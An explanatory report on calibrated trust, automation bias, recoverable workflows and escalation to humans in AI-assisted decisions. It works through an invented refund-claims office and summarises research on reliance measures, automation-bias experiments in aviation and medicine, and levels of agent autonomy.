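# Calibrated trust, automation bias, recoverable workflows and escalation to a human in AI systems

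## What the four ideas mean and how they fit together

Calibrated trust, automation bias, recoverability and escalation all concern people who work with a machine that is usually right but sometimes wrong. The research behind them began in cockpits, ships and process plants, decades before chatbots. It now applies to AI systems that recommend decisions and, increasingly, to systems that carry them out.

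The running example is an invented office that processes 1,000 refund claims with the help of an AI. The AI is right on 950 claims and wrong on 50. A clerk checks its recommendations, catches 20 of the errors and lets the other 30 through. Each of those 30 errors costs the office $200, but it can later recover $150 of that.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is, both overall and from case to case. The clerk's trust is roughly calibrated if she expects the AI to be right about 95 times in 100 and has some sense of which claims it tends to get wrong. Whatever she feels, she has to accept, change or reject each recommendation, and this behavior is called reliance. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting or ignoring a right one is under-reliance.

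Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to discount, or not seek, evidence against it. The clerk makes a commission error when she follows wrong automated advice, for example by paying a claim again because the AI recommends it, even though the earlier payment is visible on her screen. She makes an omission error if the AI, which normally flags forged receipts, misses one and she doesn't look at the receipt because no flag appeared. The 30 errors she didn't catch don't prove bias on their own, since some may have been impossible to spot from the file.

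Recoverability is the degree to which people can undo the harm of a wrong output or action within the time available. For example, a bank may be able to recall a payment this afternoon but not next month. When people cannot exactly reverse an effect, they may still be able to offset it with a later action, called compensation, such as a refund for a faulty product.

Escalation means passing a decision from an AI system to a reviewer, a person with the authority to make that decision. Sending a doubtful refund to a clerk who has no power to block it is therefore not escalation.

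### Where the ideas come from

Much of this literature goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control in plants where machines ran the process and a human operator stood by for abnormal conditions. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and tried to remove him, but they left him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, these were watching the machines and taking over when they failed.

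People are poor at both monitoring a machine and taking over from it. Drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Checking the machine's work is also ironic, because the company installed the machine to do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

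Escalation and recoverability both appear in early form in Bainbridge's paper. An operator who noticed trouble could call a more experienced colleague, though Bainbridge pointed out that the colleague would be out of practice too. Operators working by hand often corrected their slips within seconds because they saw the effects at once, but people setting up automatic equipment kept making the same types of mistake when the feedback was inadequate. Bainbridge also doubted that making operators keep a log would force them to pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

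Bainbridge also describes operators rejecting good automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave this failure and its opposite their lasting names. "Use" is the operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. If one claim in 1,000 is forged and the alarm also goes off on 1% of honest claims, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and a clerk might reasonably stop looking at them. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the person's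 job becomes whatever is left over. Bainbridge made a similar complaint. "Overreliance" and "under-reliance" are clearer words today, since "misuse" of AI now usually means using it to do harm.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See use trust to explain why people misuse and disuse automation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

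In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also prevent reliance. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it, so a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people will do.

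Later work on AI supports this. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was terrible at maths but relied on it anyway, because at two in the morning they had nobody else to ask.

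Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a controlled experiment, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students discussed five two-choice reasoning questions with a chatbot and saw the correct answer after each one. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four. On the fifth question, 61% of that group still ended up with the chatbot's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with about 40% if they had switched by chance. But in a survey afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

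Following the chatbot's answer was not always a mistake, since it was right about half the time on the fifth question, and the researchers had picked a question on which each student felt unsure. The students also did not ignore its record. In the group whose chatbot had been right every time, 95% took its answer. But students whose chatbot had always been wrong had no reason to think it was about to improve. With only two options, they could have treated its answer as a decent sign that the other one was right, and most did not.

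So reliance needs its own standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition in which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Under this definition, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though the results would be good most of the time.

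### Overall calibration and resolution

Lee and See distinguish two ways trust can fit a machine. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Too much trust for the machine's capability is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust rises and falls with that capability. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the interest in calibrating trust to a 1987 model by Muir, and credit work by Cohen and colleagues in 1998 as the basis for Lee and See's scheme.

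The refund office shows why matching trust to average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose 800 of the claims are routine and the AI gets 8 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. The other 200 have foreign receipts, and it gets 42 of those wrong, or 21%. A clerk who gives every recommendation the same 95% trust is right about the overall accuracy, but her trust has no resolution. She will trust the AI slightly too little on the routine claims and far too much on the foreign ones, where most of the errors are.

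Lee and See add the idea of specificity. Trust can attach to one function or mode of the machine or to the whole machine, and it can follow changes from moment to moment or only over the long run. If a clerk trusts the AI's arithmetic but not its reading of handwriting, that trust has functional specificity.

All of this assumes that somebody can establish the correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have overextended trust calibration to decisions where nobody can. Their example is a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool for advice at a fork in the trail. The tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. But that path has no trees for shelter, a storm catches the hiker, and he falls and injures his head. The recommendation was right and trusting it was warranted, but we still can't tell from this whether seeking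 the shortest path was sensible. This is a fair limit on trust calibration. The idea mostly applies to refund claims, because the office can audit a claim against its rules, but mostly not to advice on whether to change careers.

### Three arrangements of person and AI

How much a wrong output matters depends on what must happen before it takes effect. In the simplest arrangement, the AI only recommends paying or refusing a claim, and nothing happens until the clerk enters a decision herself.

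The other two arrangements involve an agent, an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages. One kind of agent acts only after a person approves. It prepares the refund, fills in the amount and waits for the clerk. Another kind acts while a person watches. It pays the refund, and the clerk sees a line in a log recording the payment.

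Researchers have proposed finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the AI for help, which is close to the advising arrangement. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives direction while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

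Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design decision. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also warn that, at the approver level, users may lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever appears, and the agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. The second is an escalation problem, because the approver never sees a case that the agent wrongly treats as routine.

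When the agent acts first, the clerk can no longer prevent the error, so the main protection is what she can do afterwards. An off-switch can stop the next bad refund but can't reverse one that has already gone out. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes a level of autonomy at which users can later correct, override and compensate for the system's automatic decisions. Giving users these abilities requires building considerably more than an off-switch.

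### Putting the ideas into one sum

The office's loss is a product of three numbers:

unrecovered loss = number of AI errors × share that get through × loss left after recovery

With the figures above, that is 50 × 0.6 × $50 = $1,500. The formula is a simple aid for keeping the ideas separate and is not based on any study.

Calibrated trust and automation bias determine the second factor. If the clerk let through 15 errors instead of 30, the share would fall to 0.3 and the loss to 750 dollars. Recoverability determines the third factor. If the office could get back 175 dollars of each 200 instead of 150, the loss would also fall to 750 dollars, even if the clerk were no more alert. If the office could get back nothing, the 30 errors would cost 6,000 dollars.

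Escalation decides which cases a person sees, so it also affects the share of errors that get through. Suppose the office stops showing the clerk the 800 routine claims and sends her only the 200 with foreign receipts. She now has five times as long for each claim, and say she catches half of the 42 errors among them. She misses the other 21 and never sees the 8 in the routine claims, so 29 errors get through, for a loss of 1,450 dollars. That is slightly better than before, and she has read only a fifth of the claims. The result depends entirely on the office having guessed correctly where the errors were.

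Improving one factor can also worsen another. Bainbridge warned that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If a better AI made 25 errors instead of 50, but the clerk relaxed so much that 90% of them got through, the loss would be 25 × 0.9 × 50 = 1,125 dollars. Halving the AI's errors would then reduce the loss by only a quarter.

This calculation includes the wrong recommendations that the clerk accepts but leaves out the correct ones that she rejects. If she also overturned 38 of the AI's 950 correct recommendations, or 4%, the office would end up with 68 wrong decisions, 30 of the AI's and 38 of her own, compared with 50 if there were no clerk.

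## How to measure whether people rely on an AI the right amount

Overreliance and under-reliance need separate rates. Suppose the clerk in the refund office still accepts 30 of the AI's 50 wrong recommendations but now rejects only 10 of the 950 right ones.

| | AI right (950) | AI wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk accepts | 940 | 30 |
| Clerk rejects | 10 | 20 |

Her overreliance rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her under-reliance rate is 10 out of 950, or about 1%. The only options are to pay or to refuse, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. She makes 40 wrong decisions in total, 10 fewer than the AI would make by itself.

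Many studies report only how often people accept the AI's recommendations. By that measure the clerk looks almost ideal, because she accepts 97% and a perfect clerk would accept 95%, yet she misses most of the AI's errors. A clerk who rejected 50 recommendations at random would look even better, because her acceptance rate would be exactly 95%. But she would accept about 48 wrong recommendations and reject about 48 right ones, making about 96 wrong decisions in total.

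Researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of excessive reliance. Under one, people rely too much if they accept suggestions more often than the AI is right. The clerk does, since she accepts 97% of suggestions and the AI is right 95% of the time. Under another, she would be relying too much only if she accepted wrong suggestions more often than right ones, but she accepts 60% of the wrong ones and 99% of the right ones.

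### What the person would have answered alone

The table doesn't show whether the AI changed the clerk's mind. When she accepts a wrong recommendation, the AI may have talked her out of the right answer, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then revise if they want to. They compute two ratios, using only the cases where the person and the AI disagree:

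relative AI reliance = times the person switches to right advice ÷ times the person starts out wrong and gets right advice

relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a right answer ÷ times the person starts out right and gets wrong advice

Suppose the clerk writes down her own answer before she sees the AI's, and that this doesn't alter her final decisions.

| Clerk's first answer | AI's recommendation | Claims | What she does |
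|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 | Stays right |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | Switches on 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | Keeps her answer on 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Stays wrong |

Her relative AI reliance is 90% and her relative self-reliance is 57%. Of the 30 errors she let through, 15 were due to the AI's advice, and she would have made the other 15 without it.

Recording people's first answers also allows other ways of counting over-reliance, which can make the same behaviour look very different. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7% for people answering questions with AI help, measured as a share of the questions they had right at first. Counted that way, the clerk's rate is also 1.7% (15 out of 885).

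Schemmer and colleagues tried their ratios on 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. In the group with highlights, relative AI reliance was 38.9% rather than 29.6%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and relative self-reliance was about the same (69.5% and 71.9%). AI reliance was low in both groups, but people who mostly ignored the advice lost little accuracy, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Its normal accuracy was 86%.

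The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, and a single combined score could hide this trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best source for typical values. It pools 10 datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements where the AI was right and 13 where the person was. Under-reliance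 therefore led to about 14 wrong decisions per 100 cases, and overreliance led to about 3. People would have made more right decisions on these disagreements if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

Studies that have people answer before they see the AI's advice may overstate how stubborn people are in ordinary use. Someone who has just committed to an answer is probably less willing to accept the AI's answer than someone who sees it first, as most users of AI tools do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they got the advice.

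### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person sides with the AI from how well she chooses when to do so. This resolves a contradiction in the usual measures of reliance. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, it seems she should have followed its advice more often. But in several such experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less often.

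Their method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between her first answer and the AI's. In the refund office, with one point for each right decision, it works like this:

1. Always following the AI scores 950 and always following the clerk's first answer scores 885. The better of these, 950, is the baseline.
2. An ideal chooser picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. That scores 985, because both are wrong on 15 claims. The most that combining them can add is therefore 35 points.
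3. The clerk scores 960, so she gains 10 of the 35.
4. She sides with the AI in 105 of the 135 disagreements. The ideal chooser does so in 100. If the ideal chooser had to side with the AI 105 times, it would accept 5 wrong recommendations and score 980.

The clerk loses 5 points by siding with the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 20 by siding with it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Urging her to trust the AI a bit less would recover 5 points at most. To recover the other 20, she needs help seeing which recommendations are wrong.

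The figure of 985 is an upper bound because the ideal chooser has hindsight and some errors may be undetectable from the file. Guo and colleagues also compute a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

A reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, found that participants did accept too much advice, as the original paper had suggested, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar weakness in explanations. Adding them raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

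So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) brings in costs through signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. It describes a checker by two numbers. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs she catches) − z(share of right outputs she overturns)

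Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The clerk catches 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 1.05% of right ones, so her d′ is −0.25 − (−2.31), or about 2.05. A clerk who rejects outputs at random has a d′ of about zero.

The other number, the criterion, is how much evidence of an error she needs before she overturns the AI. If right decisions carry no extra reward, the best threshold is:

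(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of overturning a right one ÷ cost of missing a wrong one)

If wrongly overturning the AI is as bad as wrongly accepting its answer, the threshold is 950 ÷ 50 = 19. She should overturn the AI only if what she sees in the file is at least 19 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Her behaviour implies a threshold of about 14, which is close enough to 19 that she makes almost no extra errors.

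Suppose instead that a missed error costs $50 and overturning a correct recommendation costs $10 in rework. The best threshold falls to 3.8. With the same sensitivity, she would catch about 32 errors instead of 20 and overturn about 44 correct recommendations instead of 10. She would make more wrong decisions, 62 rather than 40, but their total cost would fall from $1,600 to about $1,330. An overreliance rate of 60% can therefore be about right in one office and far too high in another, depending on how much each kind of mistake costs.

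### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people how far they trust an AI is much easier than recording their decisions and checking them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of AI use, describes the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item version of it, the S-TIAS. McGrath and colleagues tested both on modern AI applications in 2025. Scores changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

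Self-reports are less closely linked to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire did not reflect the difference in how often people took correct advice.

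Even with an accurate trust score, nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is good without knowing the system's ability. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) therefore left out papers that didn't specify that ability from its survey of 96 papers on calibrating trust. None of the 96 reported a field study, so this evidence comes from laboratories and online panels.

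Behaviour doesn't show why someone made a decision. A log records the same click whether the clerk checked the receipt or didn't open it. It also gives little idea of what she'll do when the AI gets better or worse.

One method is to ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy, such as how many of its next 100 answers will be right, and compare their estimates with the actual result. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked such estimates in 240 people who used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end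 of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A record of accepted answers wouldn't show that a user trusts the AI's travel plans partly because it was good at grammar.

### When no answer is objectively right

Like calibrated trust, these rates can be measured only when the right answer is known. Suppose a loyal customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline, and the rules let the clerk decide. Two experienced supervisors could disagree about whether to grant the refund without either being wrong.

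*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews evidence that people disagree about subjective material in stable and coherent ways, so labeling by majority vote hides the disagreement without settling it.

Benk and Sokol object to the benchmark of Guo and colleagues on similar grounds. The benchmark assumes known payoffs and a fixed set of options, and they argue that it works only when the decision problem is already defined. They add that an AI can change what its user wants during a conversation, which shifts the standard for judging its advice. Both objections seem correct.

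Researchers can still measure influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. If the AI recommends the late refund on Monday and advises against an identical one on Tuesday, and the clerk follows the advice both times, she is relying on it too much, whichever decision was better.

### Is the person plus the AI better than either alone?

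An organisation may care less about reliance than about how well the person and the AI perform together. It can test whether the person does at least as well with the AI as without it, or whether the two together do better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, cite earlier experiments that show why people working with an AI should be compared with both the people alone and the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, better than people alone but worse than the AI. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, better than either alone. A pair can also beat the AI but do worse than the person alone, as would happen if a specialist who is right 98% of the time fell to 96% after advice from an AI that is right 95% of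 the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall loss or gain.

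Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with a largely new set of studies, 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second comparison. Results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

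Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits the earlier results, because dividing the work means the person doesn't have to judge every recommendation.

Conversation may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed results from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a chatbot. They scored 55.5% alone and an estimated 24 percentage points more with GPT-4o, beating the 71% that GPT-4o scored by itself. Llama-3.1-8B added about 16 points, though it scored only 39% by itself. People also improved on questions that the chatbot could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Both models date from 2024, and people would have less to add to a model that gets nearly everything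 right.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people received advice from an AI but could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. On the law-school questions, people with advice had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but that advantage did not generalise beyond the questions in the experiment. With one-way advice, the overall result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

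The refund office has the same problem. Its clerk passes both tests, because she gets 96% of decisions right with the AI, while the AI alone gets 95% and she alone gets 88.5%. If the office buys an AI that is right on 990 of 1,000 claims, and she still catches 40% of its errors and overturns about 1% of its right answers, she will miss 6 errors and create about 10 new ones. That makes about 16 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if the AI worked alone. At those rates, she stops improving on the AI once its accuracy passes about 97.4%, although she still does far better with it than without it.

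## Why people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones

Psychologists first measured automation bias with flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simple simulated mission in which they tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. They knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

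Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, attribute higher error rates to this experiment, 55% for omission and close to 100% for commission. Those figures appear to come from a companion study of professional pilots. In that study, pilots who got a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never been on the display.

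Radiologists make commission errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
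|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All the radiologists saw suggestions for every mammogram, so nobody knows how well they would have rated those 12 without them. Some of the 12 may have been hard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the effect here, but a fall from 80% to 20% is too big for hard cases alone to explain.

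Other medical studies give much smaller numbers, mostly because they count something different. In the systematic review *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer and switches to the machine's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that the review's rates ranged from 6% to 11%, and they found a rate of about 7% in their own experiment with pathologists. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would get 20% of cases wrong on their own would get about 25% wrong with bad advice.

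A low rate can hide a serious problem when it is calculated over all cases. The refund clerk gave up a right answer on only 1.5% of all claims, but on 43% of the claims where she started out right and the AI was wrong.

### The causes of automation bias

The simplest cause is that checking takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion. Others also had to correct it, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. Requiring a correction for every reported error adds a little work to reporting, which can discourage it.

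*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent that could do whole stretches of a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less. Because the 20 participants chose how much to delegate, the study can't separate the effect of delegating from differences between the participants.

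A second cause is that people treat the machine as an authority. Saving effort can't fully explain why the students in the flight simulator followed the aid, because they had gauges in front of them that they knew were always right. They seem to have believed the aid knew better and taken its recommendation as an instruction. In the annotation experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Teaching people about AI may not be enough to make them sceptical, since in a trial Sánchez describes, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

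Anchoring is a different mechanism that doesn't depend on respect for the machine. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, even if the number is irrelevant. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listing price affected their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgment.

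For numerical advice, researchers measure this pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate. The weight given to the advice is therefore 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

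Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' overall accuracy. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction counted for nearly as much as their own first estimate, and for somewhat more under the time limit.

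Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent, equally accurate estimates is the best guess. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the pathologist's, the best weight on its estimate is 0.8. So the average weight alone can't show whether people anchor too much. A clearer sign of a problem is that they move towards bad predictions as well as good ones, as these experts did when they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one.

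People become complacent through experience with a machine that works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator by hand while automation monitored the engines, and asked them to step in when it missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. They seem to have learned from steady performance that they could stop looking.

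The same experiment suggests that divided attention is a cause of complacency, because the complacency disappeared when people only had to watch the engines. Someone doing three tasks gives less attention to the one that seems to be going well. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that other researchers have found automation bias in people doing a single task, perhaps because some output is hard to verify. For example, a clerk with no other task may still be unable to tell whether a receipt in a language she can't read is genuine.

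The last of the usual explanations is shared responsibility: a person working with a machine may rely on it to catch errors and check less carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors when using the automated aid. Students who had to justify something else, such as how fast they responded, did not improve. In related experiments, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone.

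These causes can all affect the decision on a single claim. The clerk sees "pay" before she opens the file (anchoring), hasn't found an error all morning (complacency), has a customer on the phone (divided attention) and knows that an auditor samples the payments anyway (shared responsibility). Researchers who measure only whether she accepted the recommendation can't tell which of these causes contributed. Different causes need different remedies. For example, hiding the recommendation until she has decided would address anchoring but not divided attention.

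### When not checking is the sensible choice

Some of this behaviour isn't a bias at all. Attention is limited, and a person who spends it where it does most good will leave many outputs unchecked. Economists call this rational inattention. In its simplest form, a check is worth doing if

chance the output is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk who reviews an AI's recommendations on claims costs the office $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. The AI is wrong on 5% of claims, a check catches half of its errors, and each error that gets through costs $50 after recovery. A check therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $50 = $1.25, which covers two and a half minutes of the clerk's time. If a proper check takes five minutes, she should accept every recommendation without checking it, though an observer would probably call that automation bias.

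But she shouldn't treat all claims alike. On the routine claims, where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth 25 cents, or 30 seconds of her time. On the claims with foreign receipts, where it's wrong 21% of the time, a check is worth $5.25, or more than ten minutes. It makes sense for her to accept the AI's recommendations on the routine claims and study the foreign ones. Rational inattention therefore justifies leaving some outputs unchecked, but it doesn't justify accepting all of them by habit.

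The argument is weaker for rare but severe errors. Suppose one routine claim in 1,000 is part of a fraud that will cost the office $20,000. Checking for it is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10 per claim, or 20 minutes of the clerk's time, even though the AI is almost always right. The clerk is unlikely to learn this from experience. After 500 claims, there's a 61% chance that she hasn't seen any fraud, in which case checking can seem as much a waste of time as it would if there were no fraud to find.

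The clerk saves her own time by skipping a check, but the office pays for any fraud she misses, and the customer loses money if the AI wrongly refuses a claim. Skipping the check may therefore be rational for her even though it is bad for everyone else. If nobody checks anything, nobody will notice when a software update makes the AI worse, and the 5% in the calculation will go out of date. Checking a small random sample would keep that number current, even when no single check is worth the time it takes.

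The effort of checking also doesn't excuse the errors in the flight simulator and the mammography experiment. The students only had to glance at the gauges, and the radiologists had been asked to read the mammogram anyway. Effort is a good explanation for why people don't open a file, but it doesn't explain well why people who look at the evidence still report what the machine suggested.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a coin-flip opinion

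The experiments above all used tasks with right answers. People usually assume that the human stays in charge of the many expert decisions that have no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

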